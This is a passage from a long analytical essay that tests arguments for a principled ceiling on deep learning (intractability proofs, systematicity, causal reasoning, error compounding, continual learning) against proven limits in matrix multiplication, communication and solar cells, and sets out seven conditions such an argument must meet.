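A model that always declines to answer is useless, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage too much guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score each answer as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a better expected score than declining.

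They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when the model's confidence is above t. With a threshold of 90 per cent, for example, a wrong answer loses nine points. The expected score for answering is then −1 at 80 per cent confidence (0.8 − 0.2 × 9) and 0.5 at 95 per cent.

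This part of the argument applies equally to people. Students guess in multiple-choice exams for the same reason, and some national exams deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage it. The minimum rates would also apply to a person who wrote reference-style biographies of strangers and had to fill in every date of birth, whereas most people would leave the dates out.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

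Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made a much more sweeping claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argued that machine learning cannot produce human-like or human-level intelligence in any practical amount of time, even with perfect data and any learning method people might invent.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that picks a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance, provided that such a program exists. They proved that no learning method can do this in polynomial time for every possible distribution of situations and behaviours, unless NP, a large family of notoriously hard problems, has fast solutions that use random choices. Most computer scientists believe that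 NP has no such solutions.

The proof turns a learning method into a way of solving another problem. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara showed that, given samples of inputs and outputs, it is hard to tell whether some short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does better than chance. If the engineer had a fast learning method that always worked, she could run it on Hirahara's samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If that program did better than chance, she would know that a good short program existed, which would solve Hirahara's problem.

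Michael Guerzhoy published an objection later in 2024, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He argues that the proof shows that some distributions are hard to learn, but that van Rooij and colleagues give no reason to think human behaviour is one of them. To repair the proof, they would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that it includes the hard cases. They would also have to account for how each learning method favours some kinds of solution over others, possibly the kind that suits human behaviour.

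Guerzhoy's objection defeats the argument in its present form. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "labelling photographs of cats", and the photographs and labels could follow any distribution, the same reasoning would show that no machine can learn to recognise cats. Machines learned to do so long ago, because real photographs of cats are much more regular than the worst possible distribution.

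If the theorem did apply to real human behaviour, we would also need to explain how children learn much of that behaviour from examples within a few years. A defender can reply that children start with brains that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. That is a fair point, but the question then becomes how much computation is enough. The theorem gives no figure because, like the results about TC0, it concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger.

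### Checking a list of five limits

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* combines several of these arguments to claim that scaling cannot remove five kinds of failure. Its theorems about hallucination vary in quality.

One proved limit is that, for any list of models, the correct answers can be defined so that every model is wrong infinitely often. Xu and colleagues had already proved this, but the newer paper uses a different construction that doesn't work. For question k, it chooses one model and makes the correct answer differ from that model's answer. The chosen model's number is the remainder after dividing k by k + 1. The paper states that this chooses every model infinitely often. But k is always smaller than k + 1, so the remainder is always k itself. Dividing 7 by 8, for example, leaves 7. The construction therefore chooses each model only once and guarantees only one mistake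 per model.

Another theorem gives the number of training examples that a model needs to learn m unrelated yes-or-no facts. To keep its error rate below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the model supposedly needs at least some constant times:

(m/ε²) × ln(m/δ)

For a million facts, an error rate of 1 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of success, this comes to about 184 billion examples if the constant is 1. However, the derivation starts from a standard formula for how many examples are enough and then treats the result as the number required. A simple calculation shows that far fewer will do. If each example states one of the m facts, chosen at random, the chance that a particular fact is still missing after n examples is at most e^(−n/m). The chance that any of the m facts is missing is at most m times that, which falls to δ when:

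n = m × ln(m/δ)

For the same million facts, that is about 18 million examples, after which a model that memorised them would almost certainly make no errors. The claimed requirement is 10,000 times too high in this case, and no choice of constant can fix this, because the formula grows without limit as ε shrinks. The paper's claim that rare facts are hard to learn is correct, since some facts appear millions of times in real text and others hardly ever, but Kalai and Vempala's theorem supports it much better.

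The paper's argument about the halting problem is sound. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a language model got only finitely many of these cases wrong, someone could add a table of corrections and have a program that did what Turing proved impossible. So a model that always answers must make infinitely many mistakes. The same is true of people, unless human thought can do something that no computer can. A model or a person can avoid the mistakes by saying "I don't know".

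Several of the paper's other explanations concern current training methods. It attributes poor use of long texts partly to too little training on distant positions, and poor reasoning to the lack of a training signal that rewards reasoning. Even if both explanations are right, developers can change the training, and they already reward reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

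### What networks can represent, and what they can learn

Optimists can cite the universal approximation theorem. In 1989 George Cybenko, and independently Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, though the hidden layer may need to be very large.

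The reason is easy to see with one input. A hidden unit with a large weight acts like a step, with an output close to 0 below a certain point and close to 1 above it. Subtracting a step at 0.4 from a step at 0.3 leaves a bump between those two points. We can approximate any continuous curve by adding up many narrow bumps and choosing the height of each. Suzuki and colleagues mention similar results for transformers.

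These results don't contradict the limits on transformers, because they allow a larger network whenever the task requires one, whereas the TC0 theorem keeps the number of layers fixed as the input grows. The required network can also be impractically large. If covering the range of one input takes ten bumps, covering every combination of 20 inputs in the same way takes 10^20 bumps.

Universal approximation isn't special to neural networks. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, but that doesn't mean fitting polynomials would produce a good translation program. The theorem for networks does count against the view that no network could represent what a person does, because if a person's responses depend continuously on a bounded set of inputs, some network can approximate them as closely as we like. But it gives no reason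 to think that the network would be small enough to build, or that training would find its weights.

Parity is a function that small networks can represent but have great difficulty learning. The correct output depends on whether an odd number of 1s appears among certain inputs, and the network has to discover which inputs count. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved that the gradient contains almost no information about which inputs those are. The parities of two different sets of inputs agree on exactly half of all cases, so a nearly correct guess does no better than a wildly wrong one, which leaves training with almost no signal to guide small adjustments. In their experiments, training did no better than chance once there were about 30 inputs.

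The examples contain enough information to identify the right inputs, so the difficulty comes from searching by small adjustments. A program that treats each example as an equation can usually find those inputs from fewer than 50 examples. A person who knew the algebra could solve the problem in an afternoon, but a person using trial and error would probably do as badly as the network, because 30 inputs allow more than a billion possible sets.

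## Do arguments from how networks learn establish a ceiling?

Many critics believe that deep learning has a ceiling but don't claim to have proved it. They argue that networks could never acquire some particular ability, and base this on how networks represent information or how training changes them. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse, collects several such arguments against the view that bigger language models, with minor additions, will be enough for human-level AI. Skalse says he is summarising the sceptics' case, not giving his own opinion.

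One argument on his list is that networks suffer from catastrophic forgetting, where training on new material tends to destroy what they learned before. Another is that GPT-3 could play decent chess but couldn't get through a small maze described in words, so it had probably memorised a lot of chess and never learned to search for a solution.

### Is the argument also true of people?

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments that nobody should change their mind because of an argument that "would say false things about humans". People forget things and are still generally intelligent. A chess player probably can't fold a protein after hearing the rules for folding, but this doesn't show that she merely memorised her chess. Shah rewrote several of the arguments with "humans" in place of "neural networks". By the same reasoning, for example, brains would be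 mere circuits that cannot reason with variables, because they have a finite size and a particular wiring.

Skalse answered that brains and trained networks may differ in a way that matters here, because how a network's units are connected depends on its training algorithm as well as its design, and the brain is not a blank slate trained by gradient descent. Evolution might have hard-wired language-like representations into the brain, while gradient descent is very unlikely to find them. Shah agreed that there was a decent probability of some such difference, but he had already allowed for it, so he saw no reason for this particular argument to change his view.

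Shah is right that an argument for a ceiling provides no evidence for one if its stated premises are equally true of people, though its conclusion may still be true, as Skalse points out. Skalse adds a premise about what gradient descent can find, so the case for a ceiling then depends on the evidence for that premise.

### Thoughts with parts

The oldest of these arguments comes from a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who can think that a blue block is on top of a red one can also think that a red block is on top of a blue one. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity. Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, quotes their principle that being able to think something "implies the ability to entertain thoughts with semantically related contents". People can also think things that they have never come across,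 such as Skalse's example that Alexander the Great never visited a McDonald's. The argument runs:

1. Human thought is systematic and can produce endless new thoughts.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts, which the mind combines by rules, much as a language combines words.
3. Neural networks do not represent things in this way.
4. Therefore networks will fail at some of what people can think.

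The third premise is more plausible as a claim about learning. It cannot mean that no network could have the ability, since networks can imitate any computer program. Nothing in the training method prevents it from producing a network that understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", whereas we never meet people who understand only one of these sentences.

Gary Marcus has made this point since the 1990s with an example that Skalse repeats. A network is trained to copy binary numbers, but all its training examples are even, so their last digit is always 0. The gradient for a connection equals the error signal at its receiving end multiplied by the value it carries. Connections from the last input always carry 0, so their gradients are 0 and training never changes them. The network learns to output 0 as the last digit whatever the input, so it typically turns 1111 into 1110. A person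 who saw 10 become 10 and 110 become 110 would guess that the task was copying.

The failure to copy the last digit follows from how gradients work, but only for networks with separate weights for each position. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, apply the same weights at every position, so what they learn about copying the other digits carries over to the last one. A network with built-in structure is still a deep learning system, even though a critic can fairly object that its designers supplied the missing rule. The example therefore sets no limit on deep learning in general.

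Marcus also wrote in his 2018 paper *Deep Learning* that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister aged over 10 but under 21 knows at once whether she has one. Two years later, the paper introducing GPT-3 showed the model using invented words sensibly in sentences when given only their definitions.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who devised the SCAN test to expose this weakness, published a more systematic result in 2023. They trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small artificial languages, each with its own words and rules, so that it had to infer each new language from a few examples. On a test of unfamiliar combinations, it got about four-fifths right, roughly the same as human volunteers. It still failed on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

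That same year, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found a failure of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn described. They asked GPT-4 about a large set of celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, in 79 per cent of cases, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity child in only 33 per cent. People have a milder version of this problem; for example, they find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards. Models can usually reverse a relation when the statement is in the prompt, so they have the ability but can't always apply it to facts stored in their weights.

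Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is therefore a good guide to where networks are likely to fail. But networks are systematic to varying degrees, and the right training makes them more systematic, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling.

### Watching and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a more mathematical objection, based on three levels of causal reasoning that the blog post *Deep Learning – Deeper Flaws?* summarises. Association concerns which things go together, intervention concerns what will happen if someone acts, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened if they had acted differently. Pearl places deep learning at the level of association.

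Suppose that two lamps, A and B, are always both on or both off, and each state occurs half the time. A might switch on B, B might switch on A, or a hidden switch might control both. Someone who only watches the lamps, however long, will see the same thing in every case. But if they turn on A by hand, B is certain to be on if A controls it, and is on only half the time otherwise.

Experiments can leave counterfactual questions open in the same way. Suppose a trial finds that half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent the recovery of everyone else. So we can't tell from the trial whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues later proved that such gaps between the levels exist for almost every causal system.

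For this limit to set a ceiling on deep learning, deep learning systems would have to learn only by watching. Reinforcement learning systems also act and train on the results. Even for a model that learns only from text, the description is misleading, because people write about experiments they have done and causes they have discovered. Someone who reads that lamp B lit up when an engineer switched on lamp A has learned about an intervention without touching a lamp. A person who could only watch the lamps would face the same limit as a network.

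Tsimenidis predicted that if anyone ever automated causal reasoning, they would not do it with neural networks. The evidence from 2023 was mixed. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could tell cause from effect in 97 per cent of a standard set of paired quantities, such as altitude and temperature, but they also saw signs that it had memorised part of the set. When Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave 17 language models lists of correlations and asked which causal conclusions followed, the models did little better than chance. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind tested the claim about passive learning by training a system purely to imitate an expert who experimented to discover causes. The system could then run its own experiments on causal structures absent from its training.

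Language models now run experiments as agents. When Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method, they tried one change after another and measured the effects. They were intervening, even though they handled some of their results badly.

### Filling in between the examples

*The limitations of deep learning* (2017), a Keras blog post by François Chollet, who later designed the ARC puzzles, argues that deep networks generalise far less widely than people do. Each layer of a network applies a simple, continuous transformation to a list of numbers, so the whole network is continuous too. Chollet compares this to gradually uncrumpling a ball of paper. To learn the right transformation, a network needs closely packed examples, and it then does well only on inputs near them, which he calls local generalisation. He argues that people can go much further because they reason with abstract models.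 In his example, people used physics to land on the moon in a few attempts, whereas a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches.

Unlike most critics, Chollet made his argument testable. He wrote that even with millions of product descriptions and the matching source code, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the program. He held that reasoning tasks such as programming were out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them". He was wrong about programming, which language models now do well.

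Continuity does not rule out much. Text consists of separate symbols, and a continuous function can take any values on a set of separate points, just as you can draw a smooth curve through any row of dots. A continuous transformation can even carry out an exact algorithm. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer trained to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, using 30 per cent of the possible sums. At first it memorised the answers, but with more training it came to represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation, which also gave the right answers to the other 70 per cent.

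Chollet also made a weaker claim, that a suitable network may exist but be impossible to train. His textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, now describes a language model as an "interpolative database" of facts and small programs memorised during training. In his account, the prompt is an address in this database, and because the contents don't change after training, the model fails on anything with no direct equivalent there. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the trick question with equal weights appeared so often in its training data. Chollet writes that developers patch such failures one at a time and that more than 25,000 people work full time supplying corrections.

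He also writes that transformers never quite learn addition, and that leading models get only about 70 per cent of sums right unless they run code. But in 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits, with each digit marked by its place in the number. The transformers then got up to 99 per cent of sums right with 100-digit numbers. People supplied the markings, but the network learned to add from examples.

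Chollet's statement that scaling has brought no progress on novelty is also out of date. His ARC puzzles were the best test of it, and scores on them have risen sharply. When o3's results came out in December 2024, he acknowledged that the model could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. His description may still fit a network that has to answer at once, but it doesn't fit a model like o3, which writes out a long chain of thought and can work out a new procedure and try it before answering.

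Any claim that models succeed only at familiar things needs a definition of "familiar" that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeded. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun, another of deep learning's pioneers, showed that if interpolation means staying inside the region that the training examples enclose, image classifiers extrapolate almost every time they label a new picture. For points scattered evenly through a ball in 100 dimensions, it takes roughly ten trillion examples before a new point is likely to fall inside that region, and photographs have many more dimensions than that. Chollet means interpolation along a curved surface that the network has learned. This is a more sensible definition, but it is hard to say before a test which problems lie on the surface.

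In 2024 the philosopher Toby Ord introduced the term hyperpolation for generalising into a dimension in which the existing data do not vary. If someone measures the height of a roof along a single straight line across the floor and finds that it traces a semicircle, the roof could be a dome or a long half-cylinder. More measurements along the same line can't settle which it is, but the two shapes differ elsewhere. If the semicircle has a radius of ten metres, then six metres to the side of the line's midpoint the dome is eight metres high and the half-cylinder is ten. Ord suggests that current AI systems lack deep creativity because they are poor at this kind of generalisation.

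Ord may be right about current systems, and the weak results on inventing research methods are consistent with his idea. But people also have to rely on a prior preference, such as one for symmetry, because the data allow several answers. Most of us also seldom come up with a new dimension for anything. Ord's idea would imply a ceiling only if training could not give a network useful preferences of this sort, and nobody has shown that it can't.

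### Learning after training ends

Chollet's complaint that the weights stay fixed after training is central to *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a 2026 essay by Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI. Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean acquiring new ways of thinking, each built on earlier ones, as a person does over 20 years in a field, rather than just keeping track of new facts. No set of notes could give a 15-year-old the same expertise. DeepMind's AlphaZero improved in a comparable way as it played millions of games against itself.

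Byrnes imagines a transformer trained to predict each move of a deep Q-network that is learning an Atari game. The Q-network starts with random moves and changes its weights as it learns which moves lead to high scores. After a million steps, the transformer's weights are fixed. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not keep improving for another ten million moves until it played far better than anything it saw in training. The Q-network improved because its weights changed at every step. With fixed weights, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could discover the Q-network's learning algorithm and run it, but a real transformer can only find the closest match among the computations it can perform.

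In his other thought experiment, Byrnes considers a language model trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed. He predicts that if the model is given a linear algebra textbook in its prompt, it won't be able to build on the subject. To understand eigenvectors it must first understand matrices, and it has only a fixed number of layers in which to do so. He thinks writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would read them with the same fixed weights and understand them no better than the textbook. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so after a few weeks the same sentences would make sense to her.

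One commenter replied that a model could write down what it had worked out in a form its early layers could use immediately, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations and to try another when one failed. The theorems on chain of thought show that nothing rules this out in principle. Byrnes accepts this, but thinks a model that laboriously imitated a computer in this way would not understand what it was doing. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both sides are guessing how much a model can pick up from its prompt.

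Some researchers claim to have trained transformers that learn how to learn by imitation. Byrnes objects that in the papers he has read, the student never clearly surpasses the best play it saw from its teacher. If you watch a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game boss and then beat it yourself in two attempts, you have learned how to beat the boss, not how to learn. This is a good objection, and it could be tested simply by ending the training data well before the teacher reaches its best and seeing whether the student keeps improving.

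One reply is that companies no longer train their leading models by imitation alone. They also use reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights in response to what worked, so the model can find methods that no text contained. Byrnes accepts that the essay did not distinguish clearly enough between several claims. He also holds that a closed system of language models could not invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights, but he did not make that claim part of the essay's argument and gave few reasons for it.

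His argument passes Shah's test, because people's brains do change as they learn. But it does not put a ceiling on deep learning, because his own examples of real continual learners, the deep Q-network and AlphaZero, are deep neural networks trained by gradient descent. He expects that someone will eventually invent a general continual learner and that it will be a learning algorithm that updates weights. He also warns readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence.

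People disagree about how much invention continual learning will take. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that models trained to use better notes and summaries may be useful enough without further changes to their weights, though it reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that methods that update the weights may be closer than people assume. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander points out that even if language models need a new paradigm, how soon it arrives depends on how new it must be. The transformer dates from 2017, training with human feedback from 2022 and reasoning models from 2024. If continual learning requires an addition on the scale of the last two, it may be only a few years away.

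### Errors that pile up

LeCun's best-known argument against language models concerns the way they write, one token after another. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

(1 − e)^n

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. That chance halves roughly every 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent means it halves about every 693 steps, but it still tends to zero as steps are added. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes LeCun's slide, which includes the condition "assuming independence of errors".

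*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the calculation: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Suppose instead that the model makes an error with probability e at each step while on track, and recovers with probability r at each step after going wrong. The chance that it is on track then levels off at r/(e + r) as the answer gets longer. The table shows the chance of being on track at the end of the answer, with an error rate of 1 per cent.

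| Steps | Never recovers | 1% chance of recovery per step | 20% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 56.6% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50.0% | 95.2% |

LeCun was worried about a real problem, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the worry to work on exposure bias in 2015. During training, a model predicts the next word of text that people wrote, but when it generates text it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Because it has rarely seen such mistakes, one may lead to more. If one mistake led to a mistake at every later step, the expected number over n steps would be about e × n²/2, where e is the error rate per step. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, that is about five mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if the model always recovered at once.

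Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the model practises on its own output and training rewards it for reaching the right answer. A comment on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that models often write a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. The probability of error therefore falls as well as rises during an answer, which LeCun's formula does not allow.

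A program that checks each step helps even more. If it catches every error and the model retries each failed step, 10,000 steps with a 1 per cent error rate take about 10,100 attempts. Without correction, a computer-checked proof a million tokens long would have an even chance of being right only if the error rate per token were below one in a million. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem for Anthropic did not need to be nearly that accurate, because the proof checker rejected faulty steps and the agents could replace them.

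People also write one word at a time, and a novelist who mistyped 1 per cent of words and never corrected any would have almost no chance of producing a clean book. LeCun's formula is still useful where mistakes are hard to notice or impossible to undo, such as when an agent deletes a file or sends a payment. It gives developers a reason to build in checks before such steps, but it doesn't show that writing one token at a time imposes a ceiling.

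### As much data as a four-year-old

In November 2026 LeCun argued that AI trained only on text will never reach human-level intelligence, comparing the data language models learn from with what a young child sees. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. A typical large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which is close to all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second.

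text: 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

At 20 trillion tokens, the text comes to 60 terabytes. LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes, which is reasonable for such an estimate. (The report's estimate of several thousand years for a person to read the text is far too low. At 250 words a minute, without sleep, it would take about 150,000 years.) LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text is a narrow, abstract part of what people know, and systems have to understand the real world.

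The calculation does little to support this. If the two totals are about equal, the model has received about as much data as the child, so LeCun has to argue that visual data are better. Byte counts aren't evidence for that, because they measure storage space, not how much anyone can learn from the data. An hour of staring at a ceiling counts for as many bytes as an hour in a busy kitchen. In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people take in and act on only about ten bits a second, across tasks from typing to playing video games. At that rate, a four-year-old's waking life comes to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure.

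LeCun's comparison does particularly badly on Shah's test, because children born blind receive almost none of those 100 terabytes and grow up as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun could reply that they explore the world by touch, hearing and movement, which may well matter a great deal. But then the kind of experience is what matters, and a count of bytes from the eyes doesn't measure that. A better argument for his side would compare words. By age four, a child has heard some tens of millions of words, several hundred thousand times fewer than a language model reads. This suggests that people learn much more efficiently, though a less efficient learner can still reach the same ability with enough data.

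The leading companies don't train their models on text alone, either. In 2023, Google trained the first Gemini models on text, images, audio and video, and OpenAI's GPT-4o also handles images. LeCun's alternative is itself a form of deep learning. V-JEPA 2, which he and his colleagues at Meta released in 2025, is a neural network that learned from more than a million hours of video, about 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake.

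## What would a principled case for a ceiling have to show?

Researchers in other fields have proved limits that lasted, and seeing how those limits work helps before asking for one on deep learning. The newest of these limits concerns an operation that takes up most of the computing time in neural networks.

### An exponent that stopped at 9/4

The textbook way to multiply two matrices, here tables of numbers with n rows and n columns, takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that two-by-two matrices need eight multiplications, and instead found a way to do it with seven. A larger matrix can be split into four blocks, and each block into four more, so the saving applies at every level and the total falls to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can reach, give or take an arbitrarily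 small margin. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries.

The record exponent fell to 2.522 in 1981 and 2.376 in 1990, then barely moved, reaching 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers still expected the true exponent to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) quotes Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology, who wanted it to be 2 "because it's beautiful". When a colleague asked Strassen whether 2 was possible, he answered "no, no, no, no, no". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He doubted them only because he saw no strong argument either way.

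OpenAI released a proof on 2 October 2026 that 9/4, or 2.25, is possible, and another on 24 November that no lower value is possible. Those who had extrapolated the early fall to 2 and those who had taken the long stall near 2.37 for the true limit were both wrong.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the second proof. For any n of 2 or more, an exact method that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n-by-n matrices, however many additions and subtractions it uses. With 10,000 rows, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the textbook method. If some method had an exponent below 9/4, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually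 be smaller than another theorem allows, so no such method can exist.

Earlier theorists had also proved limits, but only for particular ways of finding fast methods. *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014) proved limits for the leading approach of the time, and *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, 2018) did so for a much more general one. After OpenAI's faster method appeared, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) showed that the standard barriers did not apply to it. The paper also proved that the method's ingredients cannot give an exponent below 9/4, however they are combined.

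| Methods covered | Exponent out of reach | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The leading approach in 2014, used in the standard way | 2.3725 | A new technique helped others get to 2.371 |
| A wide class of variants of that approach | 2.3078 | A different approach reached 2.25 in 2026 |
| Alman's more general method, starting from the same family of identities | 2.16805 | Nobody has gone lower by any method |
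| The ingredients of OpenAI's October proof | Anything below 2.25 | The November proof ruled this out for all exact methods |

The first two theorems were correct, and researchers passed both numbers anyway by using methods that the theorems did not cover.

### A telephone line and a solar cell

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved a limit on how fast anyone can send information through a noisy channel. For the simplest kind of noise, the maximum number of bits per second is:

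capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

Shannon's theorem gives a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second for a telephone line that carries a band of 3,000 hertz, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise. A suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below this capacity, but no code can do so above it. Modems for ordinary telephone calls levelled off at about this speed. Engineers then got millions of bits per second through the same copper wires by using much higher frequencies. This was consistent with the theorem, because the wider band made a different channel with a higher capacity.

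William Shockley and Hans Queisser worked out a comparable limit for solar cells in 1961. A cell with one junction has a single energy threshold. Particles of light below the threshold pass through without producing electricity, and those above it lose their surplus energy as heat. Raising the threshold reduces the heat loss but lets more light pass through unused. The cell must also lose some energy by emitting light. The best compromise turns about 34 per cent of ordinary sunlight into electricity, and the best single-junction cells have reached about 29 per cent. But engineers can stack junctions with different thresholds, so that each layer absorbs light that passed through the one above. In 2022 a cell with three junctions reached 39.5 per cent. The single-junction limit still matters commercially because stacks are expensive and most rooftop panels have only one junction.

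### Seven conditions

These cases, and the trouble that arguments about neural networks have run into, suggest what a principled case for a ceiling on deep learning needs. It should:

1. fix the class of systems it covers
2. name a capability that people can measure
3. identify a property that every system in the class has
4. derive from that property a limit that binds at real sizes and on realistic inputs
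5. imply nothing false about people
6. leave no escape through tools, search, further training or hybrid designs
7. predict in advance which failures will stay

The meaning of "deep learning" has changed in less than ten years, whereas "one junction" has meant the same thing since 1961. A critic therefore has to define deep learning in advance, including whether a network may run programs or consult a proof checker. Otherwise, the critic could respond to any success by saying that the system was not really deep learning, and the claim could never be proved wrong.

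A principled case for a ceiling must measure the capability on a scale, such as bits per second or the percentage of sunlight converted. "Understanding" has no scale until someone chooses a set of tasks, a way of marking them and a pass mark. The score must also depend on the ability in question rather than on, say, how long an answer the model tends to write.

Finding the right property is difficult because the properties all deep networks share tend to rule out very little. Every standard network computes a continuous function, for example, but that doesn't prevent one from learning exact arithmetic. Fixed weights would restrict a system more, but some deep networks have weights that keep changing. The most promising property may be gradient-based training, since it is part of the definition of deep learning. It does prevent networks from finding hidden parities, but people can't find those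 by trial and error either.

A theorem can also be correct but matter only at sizes nobody uses. OpenAI's bound of n^(9/4)/2 exceeds n² only when a matrix has more than 16 rows, and an older bound by Markus Bläser, roughly 2.5 times n², is stronger until the matrix has a little over 600 rows. The limits on single-pass transformers are much vaguer, because they don't give a length at which a real model must fail. A theorem also may not apply to realistic inputs. OpenAI's theorem is about methods that work for all matrices, but a program written for matrices whose entries are mostly zero can skip most of the work.

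A counting argument in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* can give a numerical limit on what a model stores. There are only so many programs of a given length, so a model of limited size cannot reproduce every possible set of facts. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 16 trillion bits, enough for at most 16 trillion unrelated yes-or-no answers. If one wrong answer in ten is acceptable, each answer takes at least 0.53 bits by Shannon's theory, and the maximum rises to about 30 trillion. No training method can exceed these limits. But 16 trillion bits is two terabytes, dozens of times the text of the English Wikipedia, and a model that can look facts up in a database does not need to store them.

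The condition about people excludes arguments whose premises imply that people can't do something they do every day, because at least one of those premises must be false. It allows limits that people share, such as Shannon's limit on communication, which also applies to two people shouting across a valley.

Developers also rarely leave a network to work alone if a calculator, a search program or a second network would help. A ceiling on the network by itself is like the ceiling on one junction. Engineers can use it to decide what to add, but a pessimist about the whole enterprise has to show that no affordable addition works.

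Finally, the prediction has to be one that optimists would not make. Both sides expect next year's models to make some mistakes, so finding mistakes will not favour either side. A useful prediction includes the task, the error rate and the date, along with the claim that the errors will remain after developers have tried hard to remove them.

### Narrow classes and wide ones

Meeting the condition on the class makes it harder to meet the condition on escape, and vice versa. A critic who defines the class narrowly has enough structure to prove something, but developers can then build systems outside the class. Defining the class widely enough to prevent this makes it hard to prove anything that matters.

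Solar cells show how a ceiling rises as the class of designs it covers widens. The theoretical maximum efficiency in ordinary sunlight is about 34 per cent for cells with one junction, 45 per cent for two and 68 per cent for an unlimited stack. In deep learning, the limit on transformers that answer in a single pass covers a narrow class, and it stopped applying when developers let models write out chains of thought. The diagonal argument covers every model a computer could generate, but the wrong answers it guarantees may never come up in use.

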